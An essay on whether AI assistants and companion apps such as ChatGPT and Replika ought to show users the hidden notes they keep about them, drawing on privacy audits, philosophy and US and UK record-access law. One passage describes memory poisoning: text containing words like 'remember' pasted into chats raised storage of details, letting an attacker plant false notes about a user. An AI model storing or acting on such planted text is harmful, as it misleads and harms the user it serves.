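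Garimella suggests an experiment in which researchers ask the same questions of accounts with different memories and compare the answers. Users can try a crude version, since ChatGPT's temporary chats have an unpersonalized setting. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single comparison shows little. Users would also have to suspect something before trying it.

Garimella argues that notes about users are useful to OpenAI even though it already has the conversations, because anyone who wanted a quick impression of a person would choose the short memory file over years of transcripts. A company could use such a file to target advertising, and OpenAI may already use remembered information to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws on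 earlier warnings that people are vulnerable when an AI agent has information that they lack. This imbalance matters most when someone relies on the assistant's advice. Among 577 users whose memories Garimella profiled, 78 showed signs of relying on ChatGPT for financial decisions. If one of them asked whether to accept a divorce settlement, and ChatGPT's answer reflected a suspicion that they drink heavily, they could not discount that suspicion because they would not know about it.

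### Reasons for keeping notes hidden

A complete profile would be long and mostly dull. Willison's included the average length of his messages and the software version on his phone. A summary would serve most people better, and a developer can still make the full text available one click away. The summary can reasonably leave out device details, but not a note that changes the advice someone receives. The note about the wine is only three sentences long, so length is no reason to omit it.

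Notes that exist only for a moment are harder to display. Google says that a person's emails and photos often far exceed what Gemini can process at once, so its software picks out the relevant pieces and condenses them for each request. No settings page could list these summaries in advance, but Google could save the text that Gemini received and let the user open it alongside the answer.

Security is a better reason to hide the notes. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can read a visible profile, and a former partner in a custody dispute could use "Probably drinks more than they say" against the user. Jarin and colleagues suggest a PIN or password for sensitive memories, which would remove much of this risk. Leaving the notes off the settings page would not, because the former partner could still extract them by typing into the chat, as Willison and the auditors both did.

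Hiding notes can make the user less secure. In another part of the audit, the personas pasted in emails and documents that contained words such as "remember". The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude, which had kept no identifiers such as legal names or phone numbers from ordinary conversation, now kept half of them. An attacker could use similar text to plant false information about a user, who would be much more likely to notice it in a list they could read.

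Developers may also regard their notes as trade secrets, since a large enough collection would reveal something about how the system chooses and words them. Dash and colleagues demonstrated this by training an openly available model on about 87 examples from five users to imitate ChatGPT's memory. Human raters judged 78% of the model's entries very similar to the originals. But those examples came from the saved list, which OpenAI had already chosen to show users. A user who reads one sentence about their own drinking learns almost nothing about how the system wrote it, and OpenAI could show them the sentence while keeping its software and instructions secret.

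The most serious reply is that some notes are useful only if the user doesn't see them. For example, a user could delete a note saying that they may be planning an attack. OpenAI appears to allow for such cases, since it may use "limited" context about a user for safety in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is turned off. This is a reason to keep a small separate store for serious danger, with outside checks on what goes into it, but a weak reason to hide an ordinary profile.

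For example, a user who read ChatGPT's note about the wine might stop mentioning wine, and ChatGPT would then know less when they asked about a sleeping pill. Keeping the note secret would prevent this, but only because the user wouldn't know what ChatGPT was inferring from what they said. ChatGPT could instead ask how much they drink when they bring up the pill, and explain why it matters. They might not answer truthfully, but ChatGPT's guess could also be wrong, and asking would at least let them decide what to disclose. Some people would be hurt to read the guess, especially in companion apps, though a developer could warn them before showing it.

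### Inspecting and editing

Feng and colleagues examined 22 AI agents for user interface features that regulators could require. One is a memory that users can inspect, correct and delete. Developers already have a reason to offer this, because it makes their products easier to use, but the researchers want a rule so that companies can't drop the feature when it becomes inconvenient or hide it deep in a menu. ChatGPT's recent history gives some support to this worry, because OpenAI has replaced a list of memory entries with a summary that leaves things out, although some users can still switch back to the list.

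A rule that only required a memory page would change little, because ChatGPT already has one. Jarin and colleagues propose a better standard, which requires a company to disclose all information associated with a user that can influence the system's future behaviour. This would cover the guess about the user's drinking wherever OpenAI kept it. Claude's small gap in the audit suggests that a commercial product can come close to meeting this standard. But Claude also stored only 31.3% of the planted details, against ChatGPT's 80.7%, which makes full disclosure easier.

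If users can edit the notes, some will delete true ones and get worse advice. But users can already mislead an assistant by lying to it, and they mostly bear the consequences themselves.

Garimella found that 5.8% of memory entries identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner. A complete and editable memory page would let the user with the wine note correct what ChatGPT has recorded about the separation, but the former partner still couldn't see that record.

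## Companion apps that keep a diary about the user

Companion apps offer conversation with a simulated friend, partner or mentor. Their users may mind hidden notes more than ChatGPT's users do, because a note like "Probably drinks more than they say" hurts more when it seems to come from a friend. Replika, one of the oldest of these apps, keeps a diary that the user can read and other records that the user can't.

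The American company Luka has run Replika since 2017. Its chief executive, Klochko (2026), writes in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* that more than 40 million people have come to Replika. Every's *Artificial intimacy* presents the diary as a way to glimpse the companion's "inner world", a phrase that also appeared on an older Replika home page. Vincent promised Claude that nobody would read its journal, whereas Luka rewards people for reading Replika's. A Replika blog post lists diaries among the activities in the app's Quests, which reward users with virtual coins, gems and gifts. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, also gives reading the diary as an example of such a task.

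The diary can make the companion seem more alive. In an app store review, one Replika user called the diary endearing because "it's almost like they are really sentient". But Luka, on a Replika help page, calls the app a tool and attributes its words to patterns in data, "not conscious thought or awareness". If so, the diary has no private thoughts to reveal and is another message to the user, laid out like something private. It is also a record of the user, as the journalist Hunt presents it in *The chatbot kept a diary about me*.

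### What Replika shows and what it keeps back

Replika's Memory tab lists facts about the user, their pets and the people in their life. Users can open and remove each entry, according to Replika's *Profile Information*. But on another help page, Replika's developer, Luka, says that only some memories appear in the tab. Others belong to "a deeper system that draws on patterns from your overall conversation history", and the app develops a sense of the user's personality over time. A suspicion about the user's drinking seems more likely to be part of that system than to be listed in the tab.

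The retention periods below come from Replika's *Privacy Policy*, and the four-month limit from Replika's *Is the chat history infinite*, as it stood in April 2026.

| Record | What the user can read | How long Luka keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | All entries | While the account exists |
| Saved memories | All entries in the Memory tab | While the account exists |
| "Deeper system" | Nothing in the Memory tab | The policy doesn't list it separately |
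| Text conversations | The past four months | 24 months |

These periods matter when a note is wrong or out of date. Suppose the user told Replika about a few bad weeks after the separation, and it saved "Drinks most evenings." Four months later, the user can no longer look up what they said. After two years, Luka has also deleted the conversation, but the memory stays as long as the account does. The user may have stopped drinking long before then, but nobody can check the note against what the user said.

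Luka also advises people to delete memories only when necessary, because the system works best when left to run automatically. The hidden part of Replika's memory may be fairly small, since its memory page left out much less than ChatGPT's in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. But that audit covered only facts, not Replika's conclusions about anyone's personality.

Another companion app shows users conclusions of that kind. The New Girl's *Your Companions Remember What You Share And Now You Can See It* (2026) announces a panel with everything a companion has learned about the user, including their personality and "your relationship dynamics". An icon pulses when there is something new to read. Users can't verify from inside the app that the panel includes everything, but it does show that a company can let users see judgments about them and regard this as a selling point.

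### Leaving things unsaid

Luka could defend its deeper system by pointing out that friends don't tell each other everything they think. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explains why they don't in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998). The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have far more thoughts about one another than a relationship could absorb, and many of these thoughts are critical, envious or fleeting.
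2. Once someone says such a thought aloud, both people have to deal with it.
3. If it stays unsaid, they can get on with each other without having to settle it first.
4. This isn't dishonest, because everyone knows the convention and nobody mistakes politeness for a full report.

Nagel imagines two writers at a party, one of whom has recently published a bad review of the other's book. They talk a little stiffly about property and travel, and neither mentions the review, though both know about it and talk with it in mind. Nagel is defending silence about something the other person can find out. A companion could similarly avoid mentioning alcohol while the user describes their dinner, even if its note about alcohol was in the Memory tab for them to find. The example supports tact in conversation, but not a store that the user can't open.

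Nagel also values thoughts that nobody else learns of, partly because people could hardly think freely if others could see all their thoughts. This is a reason to protect the thinker, but according to Luka, Replika has no conscious thoughts to protect. The possibility that an AI has an interest of its own came up in the discussion of Vincent's journal.

The fourth step is also doubtful for an app. People can guess what a friend leaves unsaid because they leave similar things unsaid themselves, but they have no experience of being a chatbot. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it ended with each conversation, others thought their chats went into the model's training, and several said they didn't know how it worked. A convention can't make the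 app's silence honest if users don't know about it. Calling the diary a glimpse of an "inner world" makes this worse, because a user who has read it might reasonably believe they have seen what the companion thinks.

Another argument for keeping a companion's observations private is that a good companion needs private thoughts, which is more persuasive for people than for Replika. A friend's affection is valuable because the friend forms their own view and might have thought otherwise. If all their thoughts were visible, they would start choosing thoughts for others to see, and others could learn little from their affection. But Replika's company already designed the diary for users to read, so hiding other notes wouldn't give the companion a view of its own. Some users may still want to feel that they are talking to someone with a hidden side, and a long list of guesses about them could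 spoil that feeling. If the list is behind a menu, though, it needn't spoil the conversation for users who don't open it, just as people can enjoy films even though they could look up how the special effects work.

People also tend to forget the observations they keep to themselves, which software doesn't do on its own. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects to companies that sell memory as "being known", because a friend who knows someone also forgets, misremembers and checks in, and a log does none of this. In *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022), the philosopher Rima Basu goes further and argues that people can owe it to one another to forget. For Basu, forgetting can mean erasing information, keeping it in an archive that is hard to reach, or keeping it out of settings where it doesn't belong. A friend's unspoken doubt about someone's drinking usually fades after a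 good year, but a similar entry in Replika's diary would need an expiry date to disappear.

### Deciding who knows what

The best-known arguments for controlling personal information also start from friendship. In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), James Rachels observes that people behave differently with a spouse, an employer and a casual acquaintance, and that these differences partly define the relationships. Each relationship comes with an idea of how much the other person should know, so someone who couldn't control what others learned about them couldn't have different kinds of relationships. Rachels describes two close friends whose talk becomes less intimate when an acquaintance joins them, and asks what would happen if they could never be alone.

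Staff at Luka, the company that makes Replika, can review messages that suggest a risk of serious harm. Under Replika's policy, Luka also sends conversation data to outside companies whose models generate the replies, after taking steps to remove identifying details. Yet the app's store listing states that conversations are "not shared with any third parties". Someone who believes the listing will talk as if no one else could read the conversation.

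Rachels's argument is about the user's control over their own life, so it applies even if the companion has no feelings and isn't a real friend. Users lose some of that control when an app infers things they haven't told it. For example, a user might want Replika to know that they love cooking but not that they have separated from their partner. Even if they never mention the separation, the app might infer it from a recipe for one and a bottle of wine. If a person drew that conclusion, the user would probably notice a change in tone and could say something. An app trained to stay warm gives no such sign, so the user needs to see its notes. This argument doesn't justify showing the notes to staff at Luka, Replika's developer.

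Charles Fried, in *Privacy* (1968), describes intimacy as a kind of gift. People share with a friend or lover what they don't share with everyone, and the sharing means something because they had the right to keep it to themselves. Fried calls what people may withhold "moral capital", which they spend on love and friendship. The user who tells Replika about the separation is giving such a gift. Replika gives up nothing when it shares its diary, because Luka opens the diary to the user by design and hands out coins for reading it. The diary still looks like a gift in return, and the user may feel that they now owe Replika a confidence.

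A diary could affect how much people disclose. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe "quasi-relationships" with AI agents, in which human-like features may lead people to disclose more than they would to a plain machine. They also point out that a company may design an agent to encourage the trust behind such disclosures. It isn't known whether a diary has this effect, but Luka could find out by comparing users who have the feature with users who don't.

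Fried also gives a reason for friends to leave some thoughts unspoken. A person can love someone and still have thoughts that would be hostile to say to them, because people don't adopt every thought that passes through their mind, but they do commit themselves to a thought by saying it. This reason applies quite well to a passing remark in an assistant's chain of thought. It is weaker for a saved note, which is more like an adopted thought because the assistant will use it again.

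### Being wronged by a suspicion

The note about the wine resembles a standard example in philosophy. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. This person turns down every drink at a reception, but another guest spills wine on their sleeve. When they come home, proud of themselves, their spouse smells the alcohol and concludes that they are drinking again.

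Basu and Schroeder reason that the person would feel wronged by the spouse's belief before the spouse acted on it, and that an apology for the belief would make sense even without a harsh word. They conclude that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. One objection is that the smell was good evidence, and nobody can be blamed for following the evidence. They reply that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher. A smell might be enough to conclude that a stranger had been drinking, but a spouse should ask first.

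It is unclear whether this applies to software. If Luka is right that Replika has no conscious thought, perhaps nobody believes that the user drinks in secret. The user's complaint would then have to be against Luka, for building a system that treats people as liars on slight evidence. That still seems a fair complaint, though it is more about product design than betrayal.

Storing the note makes the problem worse because it stays until somebody removes it, whereas the spouse drops the suspicion after asking and hearing about the spill. Replika also can't be sorry the way a spouse can, so the only useful remedy is to correct the note, and the user can't do that without knowing it exists.

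On Basu and Schroeder's view, hiding the note spares the user's feelings but doesn't remove the wrong, just as a spouse who conceals the suspicion still holds it. Showing the note doesn't remove the wrong either. Their argument is mainly a reason for the system not to write "Probably drinks more than they say" based on a few recipes. A developer could act on this by requiring much more evidence for notes about honesty or addiction than for notes about food.

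### A note that no human reads

So far the user, the company or both have been able to read the notes. Replika's note about drinking might instead sit on a server where no human ever opens it. Register and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access that help describe this case. *Weak access* occurs when a party acquires information about someone, and *strong access* when a subject also perceives or understands it. A security camera has weak access to a passer-by, and the guard who watches the footage has strong access.

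They hold that both kinds diminish privacy, but that the losses matter for different reasons. If Replika can understand what it stores, the user loses some privacy as soon as it writes the note. If it can't, the note may still give a Luka employee strong access later. The note can also do damage without anyone understanding it, just as an algorithm can use personal information to refuse someone a mortgage. In Replika's case, the damage might be months of slightly stern replies about evenings out.

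Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, separate an interest in security, meaning protection from others who would use information to do harm, from an interest in "privacy per se", which comes from caring how others see us. Only an observer who attaches meaning to what it observes can threaten the second interest. In their example, few people mind if a neighbour's cat watches them through the window, but they would mind a great deal if the neighbour did. They think AI systems are like the cat, so when a machine collects information that no human reads, privacy is at risk but not yet reduced.

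Both papers accept that the note can harm the user if software acts on it, and that an employee who reads it has intruded. They disagree about whether the user has already lost privacy when the system writes the note. Register and colleagues' account is more useful to an app designer, because the user loses some control over the information as soon as the note exists, whatever happens later. Elliott and Soifer are right, though, that the user suffers another loss when a person reads the note, and a theory that treated both events alike would miss that further loss.

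The comparison with the cat is also dated. Elliott and Soifer published it in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and were thinking of systems that track phones and web browsing. A companion app, unlike a cat, can remark that someone seems to be drinking more since a separation and then ask a sensible follow-up question. Elliott and Soifer could reply that fluent remarks don't prove that the app understands them, and Luka agrees on its help page. Register and colleagues leave the question open, but they expect human-like agents to have a greater effect on how people present themselves than older kinds of monitoring had. This could be true whether or not the agents understand anything.

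Elliott and Soifer also explain why reading the notes might be good for the user. People learn about themselves from how others react to them. Someone who wants to be witty tells jokes, sees that nobody laughs, and perhaps revises their opinion of their wit. Elliott and Soifer call this a "feedback loop" and observe that automated profiling usually lacks one, because people rarely see their profiles. A companion app's diary appears to provide one. But users learn little from feedback that is always positive, and a newspaper passage on the older Replika home page says that Luka designed the app to give positive feedback. The less flattering notes might teach the user more, if they were accurate.

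### Eighteen people read what a system concluded about them

Monteiro and colleagues came close to testing what happens when people read such notes. Their tool showed each of the 18 ChatGPT users the chats behind every inference. Each participant explored the results for about 15 minutes, then picked one inference from each of six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals. The tool added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. Participants rated all twelve inferences on five-point scales and discussed them in an interview.

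Participants rated their comfort at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Afterwards, they rated themselves 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal, because the tool had brought out patterns that the raw chats didn't show.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but objected that she hadn't expected the system to make it. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised similar concerns about how the system could have inferred such things.

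Participants judged 166 inferences to be accurate but saw no good reason for the system to have 23 of them. Some said they used ChatGPT for work and didn't want it to remember remarks about their family. Others accepted an inference but thought it should expire, or that the system had inferred too much from something they had mentioned once.

People again trusted the AI platform more than advertisers or outside tools across different subjects, but they were more cautious with everyone when the subject was relationships. The table gives average comfort out of 5.

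| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target advertising | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each question paired a recipient with a typical use, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers themselves or to being targeted. In the interviews, one participant said it "gets creepy" when a system changes how it talks to them, which companion apps routinely do, and found visible advertising less intrusive.

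A study of 18 people can show that a reaction exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common it is. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of all ChatGPT users, finding 14 who were uncomfortable with at least one inference would be consistent with a true share from about 55% to 91%. But the sample wasn't random. All the participants were in the United States, most were young, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. People who worry a great deal about privacy probably don't volunteer to upload their chat histories. Each person also gave about twelve of the 215 ratings, so the ratings carry less information than they would if they came from 215 different people. The difference between recipients is better supported, since every participant rated all three.

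The results are less certain to apply to companion apps, because nobody in the study had spent a year confiding in the tool or thought of it as a friend. The participants could also open the messages behind each inference, which may have made the surprising ones easier to accept. Replika's users couldn't check an old memory this way, because chats disappear from view after four months.

### Wanting to know and not wanting to know

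Users can't tell from how a conversation feels whether a companion app judges them accurately. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an experimental companion for 14 days and compared its estimates of their emotions with their own reports over 1,093 sessions. The accuracy of the estimates had little to do with whether participants felt understood. They felt understood when the companion explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings. So someone could feel well understood by an app whose notes about them were badly wrong. The companion also failed to retain some corrections. The researchers recommend a memory that people can inspect and revise.

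Some people would still rather not read what an app has inferred about them. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and demanding coursework. Reading it brought back those struggles, and she was shocked at how much she had told OpenAI. The inference wasn't an insult, and it may well have been true. A user going through a separation might find "Probably drinks more than they say" much harder to read.

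Some people would rather not know what the notes say, which is a reason to let them leave the notes unread. But they can choose that only if they know the notes exist. If Luka hides the notes from everyone, no user gets to decide whether to look. The objection to offering a page where users can read them is that an unread opinion is hard to ignore, and many people would open the page at a bad moment and regret it.

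A developer could reduce this problem without locking the page. It could list the subjects first, for example "two notes about health", and let the user decide which to open. It could let users choose in advance to wait a day before sensitive notes appear, or to have a friend read them. As Monteiro and colleagues propose, each note could come with the messages it was based on and buttons to correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Users who never want a companion to speculate about their health could turn that off, and it would write no such notes.

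Replika could still be tactful and talk about dinner without mentioning the wine. But the user could look up what it had written whenever they felt ready, and tell Replika if they thought it was wrong.

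## Therapists' and teachers' private notes

Therapists and teachers have long kept private notes about the people in their care. A therapist may write down a suspicion about a client's drinking, and a teacher may keep a list of pupils who seem unhappy. US law often lets both refuse to show such notes to the person they describe, and UK law gives similar protection to job references. These rules are the closest human precedents for an AI assistant's notes that its user can't read, and each allows secrecy only under certain conditions.

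### Psychotherapy notes

Under the privacy rules of HIPAA, a federal health law, Americans have a general right to see and copy their medical records. One exception is for psychotherapy notes, which *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines narrowly. The notes must be written by a mental health professional, record or analyse the conversation in a counselling session, and be separate from the rest of the patient's medical record.

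Some information never counts as a psychotherapy note, wherever the therapist writes it. This includes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. A therapist therefore can't keep a diagnosis from a client by putting it in a private notebook.

Suppose the user with the wine note sees a therapist, who writes the same three sentences after a session. "Probably drinks more than they say" could stay in the private notes as a thought about the conversation. If the therapist diagnosed a drinking problem, the diagnosis would belong in the record, where the client could read it. "Avoid suggesting bars" is borderline because it is a little like a treatment plan.

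In *Does HIPAA provide extra protections for mental health information*, the US health department (HHS) gives two reasons for treating psychotherapy notes differently. They contain particularly sensitive information, and they are the therapist's personal notes, which other people don't usually need for treatment or payment. Keeping the notes separate is part of why other people don't need them. Other clinicians and insurers work from the main record, so a guess stored there could influence people who never heard the conversation behind it.

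Both reasons better explain why outsiders shouldn't read the notes than why the client shouldn't, since the sensitivity of a client's secrets is hardly a reason to keep them from the client. The rules are also stricter about outsiders. A therapist generally needs the client's authorization to show the notes even to another clinician treating the same client. There are exceptions for reporting abuse and for warning about serious threats. The Military Health System's *Info Paper Psychotherapy Notes* (2021) lists another, which lets health authorities see the notes when overseeing the therapist who wrote them.

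A client who asks for the notes has little recourse if the therapist refuses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020) also lets a provider withhold ordinary records if reading them is likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but the patient can then have a second professional review that decision. Clients can't get such a review for psychotherapy notes. They can't insist on a correction either, because providers may refuse to amend anything that the patient has no right to inspect. The compliance company J. J. Keller's May 2026 copy of the rule, *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026), still contains the exception for psychotherapy notes.

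The therapist must still answer the request, normally within 30 days. A therapist who refuses must explain why in plain language and hand over anything else the client asked for and is entitled to see. The rule permits refusal but doesn't require it, so a therapist who thinks it would help can go through the notes with the client.

### Notes in a teacher's sole possession

FERPA, the US student-records law, gives parents the right to inspect their children's education records, and this right passes to students when they turn 18 or start college. Education records include almost anything a school keeps about a particular student, except "sole possession" notes. The current rules, published as eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations*, exempt a note if it stays with the person who made it, serves only as a personal memory aid, and is closed to everyone else except a temporary substitute.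 The U.S. Department of Justice's court brief *Owasso Independent School Dist. v. Falvo* shows that the law itself also restricts the exemption to teaching, supervisory and administrative staff and those who support them.

The exemption for sole-possession notes is meant to let school staff keep personal notes private, such as a teacher's reminder of how a student behaved, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2000). The department had proposed a much narrower exemption, which would have excluded evaluations of students and any note that staff used to make decisions about them. It dropped the proposal after one commenter pointed out that even the most minor decision could count and another thought the change would eliminate the category.

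A teacher's private note can contain an unflattering judgement, and it will probably affect how the teacher treats the student. A teacher who has written "Probably copies the homework" will check that student's homework more closely. Teachers' notes are a more useful precedent than therapists' notes for anyone who wants to let an assistant keep private notes, because the exemption that covers them is not limited to a licensed profession or a particular kind of conversation.

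But teachers easily lose the exemption. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2026), an advice column from the American association of college registrars, gives the example of a counsellor who shares notes about a student with a colleague. Unless the colleague is a temporary substitute, the notes become education records and the student can ask to see them. According to a later AACRAO column, notes on a university's computer system can remain exempt, because the exemption depends on who can open them rather than where they are stored. They risk losing it if colleagues could open them even in theory. The exemption does protect notes that meet its conditions. Barnes & Thornburg's *What's Mine Is Not Yours*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which Alaska's education department sided with a school that had refused to hand over personal notes about a student.

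The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *FERPA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies the rule to the AI summaries that Zoom and Webex produce after online meetings. A summary of an adviser's meeting with a student is a sole-possession note if the adviser uses it as a memory aid and nobody else sees it. It becomes an education record if the adviser uploads it to a shared drive or a student database. Staff must check and correct a summary before sharing it, because the software makes mistakes and can miss the tone of a meeting.

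The software's summary can be private here because a particular staff member holds it and is responsible for it. The university approved the two tools only after determining that their makers would not receive the meeting data for their own purposes. It also advises staff to tell everyone that the tool is running, and to tell the student if they plan to keep the summary to themselves.

### Confidential references

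People in the UK can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The *Data Protection Act 2018* exempts references given in confidence. The reference must concern the person's education, training or employment, a voluntary placement, an appointment to an office, or a service they provide.

The secrecy of job references is harder to defend than that of a therapist's or teacher's notes. A reference is written for somebody else to act on, and a bad one can keep the applicant from getting a job. UK law has also become more protective of that secrecy. The *Data Protection Act 1998* exempted only the organisation that gave a reference, so an applicant whose former employer refused to show it to them could ask the company that had received it. Both can now refuse, according to *Exemptions* by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator.

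In return, the ICO says organisations should make clear in advance whether they treat references as confidential, and must ensure that people can challenge information they consider wrong or misleading, especially if it could harm them. It is hard to see how an applicant could challenge a referee's comment such as "Probably drinks more than they say" without knowing about it. But unlike a ChatGPT user, who can't choose who writes the profile, the applicant can usually choose a referee who is likely to be fair.

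### Does a company's assistant meet the conditions?

The three rules differ, but five kinds of condition make the secrecy tolerable. The last column applies them to the profile that ChatGPT's background process writes about the user, who can see only part of it.

| Condition | Psychotherapy notes | Teachers' notes | Confidential references | ChatGPT's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named author | The therapist | The member of staff | The referee | None |
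| Duties to the person described | Care and confidentiality | A school's duties to its students | Organisations must let people challenge errors | OpenAI's contract with the user, and privacy law |
| Limited content | The conversation and the therapist's analysis of it | A personal memory aid | An assessment for a job, course, post or service | Few published limits |
| Limited readers | The therapist; most others need the client's permission | The author and a temporary substitute | The sender and the recipient | OpenAI's staff and systems |
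| Outside accountability | Health authorities | Education authorities | The data-protection regulator | Courts and privacy regulators |

If a therapist writes "Probably drinks more than they say", the client knows who is likely to hold such opinions and can ask the therapist directly, complain to a licensing board or find someone else. If ChatGPT's background process writes it, nobody at OpenAI has met the user or thought about the sentence. The psychotherapy exception would not apply even if the user treats ChatGPT as a therapist, because no mental health professional wrote the note.

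Therapists and AI developers also have different duties. A therapist should make notes for the client's benefit and can lose their licence for exploiting the client. OpenAI has legal duties to its users too, but it also has commercial reasons to know a lot about them. This doesn't mean that it will misuse the note about the wine, but the user has less reason than a therapy client does to trust that an unseen note is there to help them.

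A developer could meet the condition on content by copying the psychotherapy rule and moving every conclusion that guides the assistant's advice into a file the user can read. The note "Avoid suggesting bars" would have to move. The suspicion about drinking could remain hidden only if it had no effect on later answers, and then there would be little point in storing it.

ChatGPT's profile clearly fails the condition on who can read the notes, since OpenAI can open it. Under the standard for teachers' notes, it is a problem even if a colleague could open them only in theory. A new version of the model also isn't much like a temporary substitute. OpenAI replaces its models regularly and the memory carries over, which is closer to a teacher handing a notebook to next year's teacher, and that would end the exemption.

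OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition on accountability. A court can order it to produce stored data, and regulators can investigate it. But these powers are most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. A therapist's client knows that the therapist takes notes and can tell an investigator where to look, while a ChatGPT user may not know that the profile contains more than the summary on the settings page.

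One could object that the conditions were written for people and that software might serve the same purposes in another way. A clinic could let clients talk to an assistant between appointments and send its notes only to their therapist, who would check them, keep them separate from the medical record and take responsibility for their contents. It is unclear whether the psychotherapy exception would cover machine-drafted notes, but most of the reasons for the exception would still apply. The claim to privacy would belong to the therapist, as it belongs to the adviser in Wisconsin, so it wouldn't cover a general-purpose assistant with no such person responsible for its notes.

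Exempting private notes from disclosure also hides less for a teacher than it would for an AI assistant. A teacher who had to hand over every note would still remember which students seemed dishonest, and no law can expose that memory, so the exemption hides only a little more than would be hidden anyway. ChatGPT has no memory of a user apart from what the system has saved, so showing the user those records would reveal nearly everything it carries from one conversation to the next.

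### When patients read their doctors' notes

Doctors once worried that open records would confuse, frighten or insult patients, and that patients would take up more of their time. These worries resemble the arguments for hiding an assistant's notes. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes*, by Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, reported in 2012 on a large trial called OpenNotes, which ran for about a year in primary care practices in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington state. Once a doctor signed the note of a visit, the patient could read it online, and most of the practices emailed patients when their notes were ready.

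The 105 doctors who completed the trial had 13,564 patients with at least one note to read, and about 82% of these patients opened one. The researchers then surveyed patients and doctors, and 5,219 of the patients who had read a note replied. Each range below runs from the lowest figure among the three sites to the highest.

| Reported after the trial | Range across the three sites |
|---|---|
| Patients who felt more in control of their care | 77–87% |
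| Patients on medication who said they took it more reliably | 60–78% |
| Patients with concerns about privacy | 26–36% |
| Patients whom the notes confused, worried or offended | 1–8% |
| Patients who showed a note to someone else | 20–42% |
| Doctors who reported longer visits | 0–5% |
| Doctors who spent more time writing notes | 0–21% |
| Doctors who changed what they wrote | 3–36% |

About 99% of the patients who answered wanted to keep reading their notes, and none of the doctors chose to stop sharing them when the trial ended. Patients sent their doctors no more messages than before. But about 60% of patients thought they should be able to add comments to a note, and a third thought they should be able to approve its contents, which nearly all the doctors opposed.

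These results probably make open notes look better than they are. The doctors had volunteered, only 41% of the patients completed the survey, and there was no randomly chosen comparison group to show whether people took their medication more reliably. The trial also left out many of the patients whom doctors worry about most. The Washington site excluded 1,023 people, mainly because of major mental illness or substance abuse, and individual doctors at the other two sites excluded another 297. A patient with a note about hidden drinking might well have been excluded.

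The three health systems nevertheless extended open notes beyond the trial to nearly all their clinicians. *OpenNotes After 7 Years* reports on a later survey that 28,782 patients answered. Of those who had read their notes, 38% had shown one to somebody else. *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients* reports that 74% of the clinicians surveyed thought opening the notes was a good idea. Among those who knew that their patients were reading the notes, 61% would recommend the practice to colleagues elsewhere.

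### Patients who felt judged

When millions of patients can open their records, even a small percentage who take offence is a lot of people. Fernández and colleagues (2021) analysed patients' complaints about notes they found judgmental or offensive. Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records*, summarise the themes of that analysis as errors, surprises, labelling and disrespectful language. They estimate that about one in ten readers take offence, based on several studies including the 2021 analysis.

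Simola and colleagues also provide some of the best recent evidence on mental health. They analysed answers from 4,681 users of Finland's national patient portal, collected in early 2022. Among people who had received mental health care in the previous two years, 25.4% had felt offended by something in their records, compared with 11.6% of people treated for conditions other than cancer or mental illness. The difference narrowed but didn't disappear when the researchers allowed for age, gender, education, employment and general health.

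Only 0.37% of the people who used the portal during the survey took part. Those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all psychiatric patients take offence at their records. The comparison between the groups is somewhat more reliable, though offended psychiatric patients may have been more likely to answer than other offended patients.

Of the 502 offended patients who explained why, a quarter complained of errors, 17% of disrespectful writing and 12% of unnecessary information. Patients who had received mental health care were about twice as likely as the others to object to a professional's opinion or conclusion. Several resented seeing a psychiatric diagnosis at the top of a note about a sore foot or a cut knee. Notes about alcohol or drugs offended 25 people, and "Probably drinks more than they say" could easily have been one of those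 notes.

Hiding the notes would remove some of this offence but none of the errors. In *Patient Experiences With Full Electronic Access to Health Records and Clinical Notes*, a study of American veterans, one man said of an inaccurate description of himself, "It was like not even me." He told his doctor, who corrected it. Another veteran discovered that an optometry clinic had called him "hostile" and felt that there was a wall between them afterwards. Reading the word left him worse off, at least in the short run, but the next clinician could have read it whether or not he had.

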